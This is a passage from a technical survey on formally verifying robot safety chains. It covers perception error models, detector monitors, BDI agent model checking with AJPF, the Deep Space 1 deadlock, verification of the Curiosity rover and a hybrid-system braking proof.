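Earlier work built one such model from all the images together. Watson and colleagues separated bright images from dark ones and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images but only 53.87% of the dark ones. In dark images where the aircraft was centred and straight, TaxiNet classified it as turned far to one side 621 times and was correct 499 times.

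They therefore defined a scenario as 20 steps in one kind of light and joined scenarios in sequence. The table gives the worst-case probability of error over two scenarios when the aircraft has at least a 90% chance of starting in the named position.

| Lighting | Starts centred and straight | Starts near the line | Starts far to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
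| bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| one model for all images | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

For an aircraft that starts centred and straight, the single model gives 0.307, which is ten times too pessimistic for a bright day and far too optimistic for the dark.

The calculation for a sequence reuses the results for its parts. For each scenario, a vector b holds the probability of error from each starting state, and a matrix A holds the probability of getting from each state to each other state without an error. For scenario 1 followed by scenario 2, the error probabilities are

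b₁ + A₁b₂

because the aircraft either fails in scenario 1, or gets through it and fails in scenario 2. Calculating A and b for every scenario in the study's two test systems took about seven minutes on a laptop, and combining them afterwards took almost no time.

Often nobody knows in what order the light will change. Suppose every scenario that starts in a state satisfying a condition φ has an error probability of at most ε and, if no error occurs, ends in a state that also satisfies φ. Then any sequence of k scenarios that starts in φ has an error probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For bright and dark light, Watson and colleagues found a φ that works with ε = 0.306. The bound for five scenarios is then 0.84, which is valid but nearly useless. The bound is tighter when each scenario is safer. Their other test system, a simulated racing car with lidar, had an error probability of zero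 over any number of straight track segments.

Watson and colleagues advise taking the high error figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse. The method assumes that the probability of each estimate depends only on the lighting category and the aircraft's state, so it treats all dark images from one state as equivalent. It also treats the measured frequencies as the true probabilities, even for states with few images.

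### Conservative perception models

A detector that finds the obstacle in 19 of 20 test images may have a true detection rate of 95%, but it could also be 80%. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, address this by replacing each single probability with an interval. Their system is an emergency brake for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. When the detector reports the obstacle, the controller chooses no braking, light braking or full braking according to distance and speed. When the detector reports nothing, the car doesn't brake. The safety property is that the car always stays more than 5 m from the obstacle. They build the model in three steps:

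1. Divide the distances to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, calculate a confidence interval for the detection probability from the test data. With 20 bins, an overall confidence of 95% requires 99.75% in each, because the chance that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances, 20 × 0.25% = 5%.
3. Widen each interval at both ends. The confidence interval covers only the average within a bin, and a detector may do better at the near end than at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a smooth curve to all the data and widen the interval by the amount the curve changes across the bin.

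PRISM then searches for the least favourable probabilities within the intervals, which for a braking car usually means the most missed detections. The theorem guarantees, with the chosen confidence, that the true chance of avoiding a collision lies between the model's lowest and highest values. It assumes that the widening in step 3 is at least as large as the real variation within each bin. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this "largely" held in their tests and leave the theory to future work.

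They tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA with YOLO11 as the detector and a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. To collect perception data, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, which produced 181,000 data points. In 500 further runs, the car started 50 m away at 20 m/s with the emergency brake active. It crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true collision probability between 0.62 and 0.70 with 95% confidence.

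For every bin width tested, the model's range contained the entire corresponding interval for safety. The range from an earlier method without confidence intervals never contained the true value, and the new method without step 3 worked only for small bins. However, the new method's ranges become wide when the bins are large. The term "conservative" refers to the safety estimate rather than the car's driving, and the car crashed in about two thirds of the runs.

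### When one miss makes the next more likely

Suppose the delivery robot's detector misses a person in 5% of frames, and three frames arrive before the last moment at which the robot can still brake in time. If the misses are independent, the chance that the detector misses the person in all three is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. Now suppose instead that the detector always misses one person in twenty, perhaps because of dark clothing against a dark wall, and always finds everyone else. The miss rate per frame is still 5%, but the chance of three misses in a row is 0.05, or one in twenty. The two cases differ by a factor of 400, and a test that counts only missed frames cannot tell them apart.

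In practice, missed detections are correlated across consecutive frames. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that detection depends mainly on hidden features of the object and its surroundings, which change little from one frame to the next. In one example from the KITTI driving dataset, a detector loses a car for three time steps and then finds it again.

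Both the TaxiNet models and the conservative ones have this weakness, because they draw each report afresh from probabilities that depend only on the current state. Wider intervals don't solve it. If the interval for the miss rate goes up to 8%, the worst-case probability of a miss in all three frames, if they are independent, is 0.08³, or about 0.0005, which is still about a hundredth of 0.05. A perception contract avoids this problem because it covers every sequence of permitted reports, including one with the same error in every frame.

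One remedy is to include the hidden cause in the model. The tracking paper gives each object a yes-or-no feature, "detectable", that tends to keep its value from one step to the next. If the delivery robot's detector has an 80% chance of missing a person again after each miss, the probability of missing them in three consecutive frames becomes 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.032. Estimating the 80% requires sequences of frames, because single images don't show how often one miss follows another.

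Perception error can also be bounded without modelling the correlation. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, discuss two ways of bounding it over a whole run. The simpler way is to bound the error at each step and add up the chances that each bound fails. This is valid however the errors depend on each other. But 95% confidence over 100 steps requires 99.95% confidence at each step, and the bounds soon become too loose to be useful.

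An engineer could instead treat each run as one data point. For the delivery robot, the engineer could record the longest streak of missed frames in each of 99 test runs and sort these values from shortest to longest. If a new run comes from the same conditions as the test runs, there is at least a 95% probability that its longest streak is no longer than the 95th value. If the engineer has only the miss rate per frame, the safe upper bound on the probability of three misses in a row is 0.05.

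### Outside the tested range

All these results hold only for the tested lighting and weather. Outside that range, the guarantee no longer applies at all, and the real failure rate can be anything. An engineer who had tested TaxiNet only in bright light would have calculated an error probability of 0.030 for an aircraft starting centred and straight, but the figure for darkness was 0.551.

Peper and colleagues propose a way to check whether a safety guarantee carries over to a new environment. They build an interval model from data in the original environment and calculate a lower limit, 1 − β, on the probability that the system is safe. They then collect data in the new environment and calculate the confidence, 1 − γ, that the perception probabilities there fall within the model's intervals. The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − γ, the system is safe in the new environment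 with probability at least 1 − β.

Peper and colleagues tested a simulated agent that had to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. The model predicted a chance of success between 0.58 and 1. In four unchanged environments, the agent always succeeded, and the confidence that the model still applied was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten further environments, they added a constant error to the agent's position estimates. The success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, and the confidence was zero in all ten.

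The test left out smaller shifts, which were too close to the original environment to classify with certainty and are probably the hardest to detect. The confidence figure is the median over all states, so it can look acceptable even when perception has changed badly in a minority of them. The theorem covers a stricter version that uses the worst state. Both versions run before deployment and need data with known true positions, so neither can warn a robot about fog that arrives during a delivery.

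### Monitors of perception

Only a monitor can give a warning during the delivery. It cannot easily detect that a person was missed, because the planner receives the same message as it would for an empty corridor. The detector's confidence scores help little, since a missed object may leave no detection to score.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) instead monitors activity inside the detector. It summarises the activity in the early layers of a lidar-based detector over four successive frames, and a small network uses the summaries to estimate whether the detector is missing an object ahead. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a version that used single frames. When set to catch 95% of the frames with a missed object, it also raised an alarm on 75.9% of the frames without one. About 15% of the test frames contained a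 miss, so in 1,000 frames the monitor would give roughly 145 correct alarms and 640 false ones, too many for a robot to stop at every alarm. *TRIM* presents the monitor as an extra signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

Comparing sensors can help show which component is at fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) calls this fault identification, as distinct from fault detection, which establishes only that something is wrong. The paper counts a wrong answer on an unfamiliar kind of image as a fault, even if the software runs without errors. Its monitor arranges consistency tests between components in a graph and, in its simplest form, searches for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results. Suppose a robot has one list of obstacles from its camera, another from its lidar, and a third that combines them. If the camera's list disagrees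 with the other two, and those two agree, a single fault in the camera's detector explains the results.

Antonante and colleagues tried several versions of the monitor on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. The monitors typically ran in under five milliseconds, and in realistic scenarios some gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident. But the tests only compare the lists with one another, so if the camera and the lidar both miss the same person, all three lists match and no test fails.

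## From the signal to a command: checking the decision-maker

Once the detector's message reaches the delivery robot's agent, two steps remain that take place entirely in software. The agent must add the belief `person_ahead` (□(s → ◇b)) and then send the stop command (□(b → ◇c)). The model checker AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) can check both steps for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification.

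### How AJPF searches an agent program

A Gwendolen plan has three parts: a trigger, a guard and a body. The trigger is usually the addition of a belief or goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals, and the body is a list of "deeds", such as performing an action or adding a belief. When an event matches the trigger and the guard is true, the interpreter puts the deeds on a stack, called an intention. An agent can have several intentions at once. On each pass through the reasoning cycle, the interpreter selects one and executes deeds from it.

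The interpreter is a Java program. AJPF runs it inside a modified Java virtual machine that can save a state and return to it later. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) point out in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* that the check takes place in advance, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

Sensors and the outside world cannot run inside the virtual machine, so an engineer writes a Java class to replace them. This verification environment supplies the agent with percepts, such as `obstacle`. The search then works like this:

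1. The environment makes a random choice, for example whether to supply `obstacle`.
2. AJPF saves the state and follows one option. Later it returns and follows the other.
3. As the program runs, AJPF records which of the statements in the property are true, for example whether the agent has a certain belief.
4. The recorded states form a graph, in which AJPF looks for a run that violates the property. For a response property, this is a run in which the trigger occurs and the response never follows, often because the program goes round in a loop.

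Louise Dennis gives a small example in a later paper, also titled *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. An agent has one plan to stop if there is an obstacle and another to follow a path if there is a path. If the path plan has the higher priority, the agent behaves correctly in three of the four possible combinations of percepts, but drives on when it perceives both an obstacle and a path. According to Dennis, the errors this method finds are typically of this kind, in which several things happen at once.

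The number of combinations doubles with each new percept. Dennis's second example, a cruise control, has four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. If the environment can supply them in any combination, there are 16 possibilities at every step. Engineers can reduce the search by making assumptions about the world. In this example, assuming that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe reduced the search from 4,906 states and 32 minutes to 1,677 states and 8 minutes.

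The assumptions can also hide faults. The original program could override a driver who accelerated in an unsafe situation. When the researchers removed this feature, the program failed the check in the unrestricted environment but still passed in the restricted one, where the driver was assumed never to accelerate unsafely. A monitor detected the broken assumption in a motorway simulation that let the driver accelerate at will.

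### What a property can refer to

AJPF adds five operators to linear temporal logic, which Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, define as follows:

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B f | f follows from the agent's beliefs |
| G f | the agent has the goal of making f true |
| I f | the agent has an intention to make f true |
| A f | the last action that changed the environment was f, and this agent performed it |
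| P f | f is a percept that is true in the environment |

The language has no "next" operator, partly because it is not always clear what counts as the next step of a BDI program. It also has no clock, so checking deadlines requires other tools.

The choice of operator for the trigger determines which failures count. *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification* describes an agent for an unmanned aircraft that should perform the action `evade` when a sensor reports that another aircraft is on a collision course. Dennis, Fisher and Webster gave the sensor a 90% chance of detecting the other aircraft and exported AJPF's model to the probabilistic model checker PRISM. They used a formula equivalent to

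□(P collision → ◇A evade)

and PRISM calculated that it holds with probability 0.9. Since the trigger is in the environment, the sensor's misses count as failures. If the trigger were B collision, the result would be 1, because the agent evades whenever the sensor reports a collision course. Even P collision is still some way from a physical hazard, since it refers to an entry in a Java class and not to another aircraft.

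### The agent that stops the inspection robot

The waste-store robot built by Benjumea and colleagues has two control systems. Ordinary ROS navigation software plans its route and produces velocity commands. A separate safety system watches for obstacles and can override those commands. The safety system is a Gwendolen agent with a single plan:

```
+too_close : {True} <-
    stop_moving,
    +stopped;
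```

On the robot, a Java program gives the agent the percept `too_close` when the shortest laser reading falls below the 5 cm threshold. The agent adds the percept as a belief, which triggers the plan. When the agent performs `stop_moving`, the Java program publishes the value `true` on a ROS topic. The agent then adds `stopped` without waiting for a report from the wheels. The property that Benjumea and colleagues verified, □(B too_close → ◇B stopped), refers only to the two beliefs.

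### Deleting one line at a time

A mutation test shows which faults a verified property can detect. The engineer makes a small change to the program, such as deleting a line, and repeats the check. If the property still holds after the change removes something important, it does not protect against that fault.

The stopping agent is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the verification environment can supply `too_close` at any time and never has to supply `stopped`. The results would be:

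| Change to the plan | □(B too_close → ◇B stopped) | □(B too_close → ◇A stop_moving) |
|---|---|---|
| none | holds | holds |
| delete `stop_moving` | holds | fails |
| delete `+stopped` | fails | holds |
| delete the whole plan | fails | fails |

The two single-line deletions give the same results as the delivery robot's two faulty plans. With `+stopped` deleted, the belief still appears on some runs because the paper's verification environment supplies `stopped` at random. But AJPF also explores the runs where the environment never supplies it, and reports a violation.

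The property in the right-hand column detects a missing command because the command is the response it requires. However, A stop_moving remains true until the agent performs a different action, and this agent has no other action. Once the agent has stopped the robot for one obstacle, the property would still hold even if the agent ignored every later one. The belief property has the same weakness, since no plan in the program removes `stopped`.

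One solution is to give the agent a second action, `resume`, and have the robot wait for it before moving again. `stop_moving` then becomes false whenever the robot starts moving again, and the next obstacle requires a new stop command.

The deployed program may also fail to respond to obstacles after the first. Its method for handling laser scans adds `too_close` but, as printed in the paper, never removes it. The plan runs when the agent acquires a *new* belief, so a leftover `too_close` could prevent the next obstacle from triggering the plan. The safety system acted several times in simulation, which suggests that code elsewhere clears `too_close`.

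### Checking that the trigger can occur

The table assumes that the verification environment can supply `too_close`, but the printed environment does not show this. Its method for generating percepts randomly returns either an empty set or a set containing only `stopped`. If no other code supplied `too_close`, the agent would never have that belief, and the verified property would be vacuous. Both that property and the property about the command would then hold for all four versions of the plan.

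The listing is only an extract, and another method or the parent class may supply the percept. Nobody can therefore conclude from the listing that the published result is vacuous. Reading the full code would settle the matter, and so would a vacuity check, in which the engineer asks AJPF to verify

□¬B too_close

If AJPF proves this, the trigger never occurs. If AJPF instead returns a counterexample, which is a run in which the agent acquires the belief, the engineer can follow that run to see what the agent does next.

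Such a check shows only that the trigger can occur in at least one situation. A mistake in the verification environment might let a delivery robot react to a person while parked but never receive the percept while carrying medicine. The engineer can test for this by checking □¬(B person_ahead ∧ G deliver), which should also produce a counterexample.

A vacuity check on the agent cannot show that the percept arrives when it should on the physical robot. The requirement covers obstacles within 5 cm of the robot, but a laser measures distance from the sensor. Unless other code corrects for this, a bumper that extends more than 5 cm beyond the sensor would hit an obstacle before the agent received `too_close`. A verification environment that supplies the percept at random cannot reveal this problem, because it contains no distances.

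### The stop override and the gap between the proofs

The stop override is a Python program between the navigation software and the wheels. The Dafny proof applies to a model of this program that Benjumea and colleagues wrote by hand. It shows that a stop request forces zero velocity and that other commands pass unchanged. In the model, one method stores each message from the agent in a yes-or-no variable, `stop_requested`, and another checks the variable whenever a velocity command arrives.

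This proof concerns a velocity, whereas the AJPF result concerns a belief. While `stop_requested` is true, no command from the navigation software gets through, however faulty that software is. But the model outputs a zero velocity only when a new velocity command arrives. Suppose the navigation software sends "forward at 0.5 m/s" and crashes, and the agent then requests a stop. The variable becomes true, but no new command arrives, so the model outputs nothing. The robot might keep moving at 0.5 m/s unless the wheel controller stops it when commands cease. The method that receives the stop request could instead output a zero velocity itself, and Dafny could verify that it does.

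The two proofs also do not meet. The AJPF result ends with a belief inside the agent, while the Dafny result begins with a variable in a different program. Joining them requires a further claim: whenever the agent performs `stop_moving`, `stop_requested` becomes true. Several things have to work for this to be the case:

- The Java environment has to recognise the action by its name and publish the message.
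- A software bridge has to carry the message from Java to ROS.
- The Python program has to receive it and behave like the Dafny model.

Neither proof covers any of these. In the printed Java code, the method that executes actions returns the same result whether or not it recognises the action's name. If a programmer misspelt `stop_moving` in that method, the stop request would be lost without an error and the agent would still add `stopped`. Both published proofs would remain valid. The formula □(B too_close → ◇A stop_moving) would also remain valid if the misspelling were only in the deployed environment, because AJPF uses a different environment.

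### The laboratory tests

Testing covers the links that the proofs leave out. Benjumea and colleagues sent the robot to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. In a simulated waste store, the robot came too close to walls and objects so often that the team had to adjust the navigation software's settings, and even then the safety system acted several times. In a physical laboratory, they put cones and barrels in the robot's way, moved some from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

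These results are encouraging for the whole chain from laser to wheels. However, the paper does not report the number of trials, the stopping distances or any obstacles that the robot failed to detect. The simulation and the physical tests also took place in different settings. *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), a project proposal, suggests simulating the laboratory so that researchers can compare simulated and physical tests directly.

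Benjumea and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept. The agent's verification does not account for perception errors, message delays or uncertain actuators, and its guarantees apply mainly to the agent's internal decisions. The safety system shares a computer and a laser scanner with the navigation software it oversees, so a single laser fault could disable both the planner's obstacle avoidance and the emergency stop. Nobody has verified the operating system to functional safety standards. They acknowledge that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's present job, but they use an agent so that it can later handle more complex responses, such as returning to a door. They also plan to use fault injection, deliberately causing failures. Dropping stop messages, for example, would test the unproved link directly.

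### The case for verifying beliefs

Given these gaps, it may seem strange to verify beliefs at all. Dennis and Fisher have defended the practice for years on the grounds that an agent should answer for its choices given what it believes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, replace the usual safety requirement □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with

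□B¬bad

so that the agent always has the belief that nothing bad is happening. One of their reasons is practical. A proof about effects in the world needs a model of the world, and no such model is exact. Its assumptions are often buried so deep that users of the result do not know what they are. Checking the agent against every combination of percepts avoids the need for a detailed model.

Fisher and colleagues also want to separate accidental danger from deliberate danger. A robot that drives into someone its sensors missed has acted on a false belief, whereas one that believed someone was there and drove on anyway has made a wrong decision. They most want to exclude the second fault. They compare the agent to a pilot, whom aircraft certifiers generally assume will act safely given the right information, but note that engineers can examine an agent's choices in detail. They leave the accuracy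 of the agent's beliefs to a separate analysis.

This is a good argument for using a belief as the *trigger*, because an agent cannot respond to a person it has no information about, and the detector's misses belong in a separate proof. The argument is much weaker for the *response*. In the waste store, the agent chooses to perform `stop_moving`. The program adds the belief `stopped` as the last line of its own plan, so the belief is neither a choice nor information from the world. If it is false, the error did not come from a sensor. The comparison with a human also favours a stricter property, since a competent driver who brakes will notice if the car does not slow down. By Dennis and Fisher's own standard, the property to verify is □(B too_close → ◇A stop_moving).

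The unmanned aircraft has the same problem. Fisher and colleagues translated a rule of the air into the property that, if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes the aircraft's direction is to the right. In a version of the agent printed in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, the plan adds the belief `direction(right)` and then performs `evade`. If a programmer deleted `evade`, the agent would still add the belief, so this property would still hold, but a property that required the action `A evade` in response would fail.

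A belief is a better response when it comes from a sensor, although the proof then needs an assumption. Fisher and colleagues met this with a simulated rescue robot that lifts rubble until its sensors report that the area is clear. They could not prove that the robot would eventually believe the trapped person was free, because the percept might never arrive. They could prove it on the assumption that, whenever the robot intends to free the person, it eventually believes the rubble is clear. If a wheel-speed sensor supplied `stopped` in the waste store, the corresponding property would be

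□(A stop_moving → ◇B stopped) → □(B too_close → ◇B stopped)

The first half is an assumption about the override, the brakes and the sensor, which engineers can test separately. If `stop_moving` is deleted, the property fails because the agent never gives the command that would lead to `stopped`. The formula still states the assumption about the world explicitly, which is the advantage Dennis and Fisher want.

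Their central principle is harder to check than it looks. Fisher and colleagues write it as

B(φ → ◇bad) → ¬Iφ

One property to verify is that the agent does not intend φ if it believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad. AJPF cannot check this directly because it does not allow ◇ inside B. A programmer can instead use an explicit belief such as `unsafe(φ)` and verify □(B unsafe(φ) → ¬Iφ). The result is useful only if the agent's rules add `unsafe(φ)` when they should, and an agent that never labels anything unsafe satisfies the formula vacuously.

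### What a planner and an executive must guarantee

The waste-store agent has a ready-made response, but some hazards require the system to work one out. Suppose porters are pushing a bed along the corridor towards the delivery robot. Stopping would leave the robot in the way, so it has to find a recess and drive into it. A planner searches for the route and a plan executive issues the steps. Four further conditions must hold for the belief that a bed is coming to lead to a command to the wheels.

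**Planning must end.** For every request, the planner has to return either a plan or a report that it found none:

□(request → ◇(plan ∨ no_plan))

The usual proof that a search ends identifies a whole number that decreases with every step and cannot fall below zero. If the map has 2,000 squares and the planner never examines the same square twice, the number of unexamined squares decreases this way, and the search ends after at most 2,000 steps. A planner that keeps trying random positions may have no such number, so it needs a cut-off. A search that is certain to end may still end after the bed has arrived, so the robot also needs a deadline.

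**A usable plan must exist.** A planner that always returns `no_plan` satisfies the formula above. The engineer can try to prove that the robot can reach a recess from every point in the corridor, but a parked trolley could make that false. A safer design includes a fallback that requires no search, such as stopping and sounding an alarm.

Proving properties about the content of plans doesn't show that a detected hazard leads to a command. Dennis describes a search-and-rescue rover with a route planner. Researchers proved that the target location is a waypoint in every route the planner suggests, which is vacuously true if it suggests none. Another requirement is that the executing agent orders the rover to follow the route if the agent believes the current goal is the charger *and has a plan to get there*. A rover with a failing battery and no route to the charger satisfies both properties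 and stays where it is.

**The hazard must interrupt current work.** When the bed appears, the agent may be halfway through a delivery, and its intentions to deliver and to respond to the bed can then both issue commands. Fisher and colleagues found such a fault in a satellite agent. If the satellite received a message to move to a new position while it was returning to its old path, its goals and plans could interact so that it tried to move to two places at once. They discovered this when they failed to prove that the satellite would always eventually get onto its path.

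The simple stopping rule has the same weakness. An agent can satisfy □(b → ◇c) by sending the stop command and then, on the next reasoning cycle, sending `drive` because the delivery is unfinished. A property that excludes this is

□(A send_stop → (¬A drive W B path_clear))

After a stop command, the agent does not send `drive` until it has the belief that the path is clear.

Interruption can also fail because the agent is waiting for an action to finish. If the action `drive_to_ward` does not return control to the interpreter until the robot arrives, the agent cannot process a new percept on the way. AJPF will not detect this failure if the verification environment completes every action instantly.

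A hazard that is present from the start may not count as an interruption. In Dennis's cruise control, losing the belief `safe` triggers braking, so the verified property applies only to runs in which the car holds that belief at some point. A car that starts in danger and stays there never holds the belief and so cannot lose it. The program therefore never triggers braking, and the property does not require it to.

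**The executive must dispatch the step.** Even when a plan is complete and correct, the executive may never dispatch the command, as happened on a spacecraft in 1999.

### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

In May 1999, NASA put its Deep Space 1 probe under the control of Remote Agent, a program made up of a planner, an executive and a component that diagnosed faults. During the experiment, the executive failed to send a planned command to turn off the ion engine. The software had deadlocked without crashing. Two of the executive's threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time, were each waiting for the other.

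Havelund, Lowry and colleagues (2000) analysed the fault in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. Thread 1 checks whether a new event has occurred and finds none, so it prepares to sleep until one does.
2. Before thread 1 falls asleep, thread 2 signals an event. No thread is asleep yet, so the signal wakes nothing and is lost.
3. Thread 1 falls asleep and waits for a signal that has already been sent.
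4. Thread 2 waits for thread 1 to respond, and neither can continue.

The fault appears only if thread 2 acts in the brief interval between the check and the start of the wait, which had never happened in ground testing. A model checker does not depend on luck to find the fault, because it tries every order in which the threads can run. The fix is to make the check and the start of the wait a single operation that no other thread can interrupt.

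Before the flight, NASA researchers had used the model checker SPIN on part of the executive. They found five errors in how its threads interacted, one of which had the same structure as the later deadlock. But the deadlock occurred in a neighbouring part of the software, which the first analysis had not focused on. A second SPIN analysis after the flight found it quickly. Checking the plan alone would not have revealed the fault, because the plan already included turning off the engine.

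## From the command to a physical effect

For the delivery robot, □(c → ◇e) means that whenever the agent sends the stop command, the robot eventually stands still. For this to happen, other programs must carry the command to the wheel controller, and the brakes must stop the robot. A model checker can verify the programs, but verifying the braking requires a model of the robot's motion.

### Delivering the command

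The command may go to the wrong program, such as the one that opens the medicine compartment, or get lost on the way. Another program may also override it. If the wheel controller always acts on the newest message, a "forward" from the navigation software cancels a stop that arrived a moment earlier. The waste-store robot therefore has a stop override that commands pass through before they reach its wheels. Without a report of the outcome, the agent cannot determine whether to try again.

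A program that publishes a command on a ROS topic gets no report of whether the command was carried out. For tasks that take time, programmers can use an action library, in which one program (the client) sends a goal to another (the server). The server carries out the goal, sends feedback along the way and returns a result. The client can also cancel the goal.

In *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover*, Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues (2020) added a Gwendolen agent to a ROS simulation of NASA's Curiosity rover and checked the resulting system. The agent replaces the people on Earth who make most of the real rover's decisions and whose messages take between 4 and 24 minutes to reach Mars. The simulated rover starts at a point o and then patrols three waypoints, A, B and C. It should skip a waypoint while radiation there is high, and keep its arm and mast closed in strong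 wind.

The wheels, the arm and the mast each have a client and a server. When the agent performs an action, a software bridge passes it to the relevant client, which sends a goal to the server. The wheel server then publishes speeds for the six wheels and sets them all to zero after each movement.

### Three sets of proofs about the rover

Cardoso and colleagues used a different tool for each part of the system. With AJPF, they proved a property of the agent for each waypoint. For waypoint C it was

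□(A move_to_waypoint(C) → ◇B at(C))

The property states that whenever the agent performs the action of moving to C, it eventually believes that it is at C. This links a command to a belief, and the check involves no physical movement. For the property to hold on every run, either the agent's plan must add `at(C)` itself or the verification environment must always eventually report arrival, so the check assumes that the rover arrives. The real rover's belief could also be false. Cardoso and colleagues mention dead reckoning as one way of controlling the rover's movement. Dead reckoning estimates position from the rover's own motion, so if the wheels spin in loose sand, the estimated position can change while the rover stays where it is.

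The second tool was Dafny, in which they modelled how the agent responds to readings from its surroundings. They proved three conditions:

- The agent selects no actions until the wheels, arm and mast are ready.
- If wind speed and radiation at a waypoint are both below 5, the model classifies the environment as `Fine`.
- The rover is never at waypoint B while the environment's status is `Radiation`.

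The last condition is an invariant of the agent's decision loop, written `!(current == B && env == Radiation)`. Both `current` and `env` are variables in the model, so the proof does not connect them to the rover's true position or to a radiation sensor. The condition for `Fine` requires that classification for readings below 5 but does not rule it out for higher readings. A faulty method that classified every environment as `Fine` would therefore satisfy it. The invariant would also hold, because `env` would never equal `Radiation`, even if the rover were parked in dangerous radiation. Excluding this fault requires the converse condition, that a reading of 5 or more never produces `Fine`. A rover that never leaves its starting point also satisfies all three conditions.

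For the messages between clients and servers, Cardoso and colleagues used Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a notation that describes programs by the order of the events they take part in. In CSP, a → b → SKIP means that event a happens, then event b, and then the process ends. They built CSP models from the ROS code and used the model checker FDR4 to check that:

1. When a client sends a goal, the correct server begins to execute it.
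2. When a client sends a goal, it eventually receives a result.
3. When the agent instructs a client to act, the server informs the agent that it is ready, and the agent eventually receives a result.

Of all the proofs about the rover, these come closest to command delivery. The first check rules out a wheel command that ends up at the arm, and the third covers the exchange from the agent's instruction to the result. However, they apply to the models, so they hold for the real rover only if its code behaves the same way and its network is as reliable as the modelled one. The process printed as an example of the second check is

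send_goal_arm?_ → executeGoal.arm → SKIP

It has no event for the result, so it looks more like an example of the first check.

A result is also only a message, so a server that published wheel speeds and then reported success would pass all three checks even with the motors unplugged. For an emergency stop, the important message is the one that cancels a drive already under way, and none of the three checks covers it.

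Cardoso and colleagues also generated monitors from the formal models. One intercepts messages between nodes and checks that wind speed and radiation are positive, and that the status is `Fine` when both are below 5, which is the same one-way rule as in the Dafny model. They left linking the verification results for future work. The CSP checks show that a result comes back, and the AJPF property depends on the belief `at(C)`, but no proof connects that result to the belief.

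A designer can also make safety depend less on a stop message arriving by making the robot stop by default. Suppose the delivery robot's wheel controller drives only while it keeps receiving a "clear to move" message, and brakes if none has arrived for 0.2 seconds. A crashed agent, a broken cable or a misspelt topic name then stops the robot. The engineer has to verify a timer in the wheel controller instead of the whole route of a stop message. However, the robot will stop needlessly whenever the network is slow, and the timer won't stop it if a faulty program keeps sending "clear to move".

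### A proof about braking

Even a wheel controller that receives every command can slow the robot only as fast as the brakes and the floor allow. A proof about this has to combine software, which makes decisions at separate moments, with motion, which is continuous. Systems of this kind are hybrid systems, and differential dynamic logic is a language for stating and proving properties of them. Its programs use these building blocks:

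| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x := θ | set x to the value θ |
| x := * | set x to any real number |
| ?F | continue only if F is true |
| α; β | run α, then β |
| α ∪ β | run either α or β |
| α* | repeat α any number of times, including zero |
| {x′ = v & F} | let x change continuously at rate v while F is true |
| [α]φ | φ is true after every possible run of α |

Fulton and colleagues use it to describe their car approaching a stop sign. The car is at position x with speed v, and the sign is at m. The car can brake at a rate b or accelerate at a rate A, and its software makes a new decision at least every ε seconds. The claim is that the car never passes the sign:

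```
v² ≤ 2b(m − x) ∧ v ≥ 0 ∧ A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →
[ { { a := −b
      ∪  ?(2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)); a := A };
    t := 0;
    { x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε }
  }* ]  x ≤ m
```

On each pass through the loop, the software can always brake, but it can accelerate only if the test after the question mark is true. The car then moves for at most ε seconds before the next decision.

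Engineers can prove such formulas in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. The proof needs an invariant, and here v² ≤ 2b(m − x) works. A car braking at rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops, so the invariant means that the car still has room to stop before the sign. The argument has four steps:

1. **The invariant is true at the start**, because the formula assumes it.
2. **Braking preserves it.** As the car moves, 2b(m − x) falls at the rate 2bv. Its speed falls at the rate b, so v² also falls at the rate 2bv, and the inequality stays true.
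3. **Accelerating preserves it if the test was true.** After ε seconds, the speed is v + Aε and the car has travelled εv + Aε²/2. The invariant then requires (v + Aε)² ≤ 2b(m − x − εv − Aε²/2). Multiplying this out gives exactly the test in the program. Any earlier moment needs less room.
4. **The invariant implies the claim.** Since v² cannot be negative and b is positive, m − x cannot be negative either.

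For a robot that holds a constant speed between decisions, A is zero, and dividing the test by 2b gives

distance ≥ v²/2b + εv

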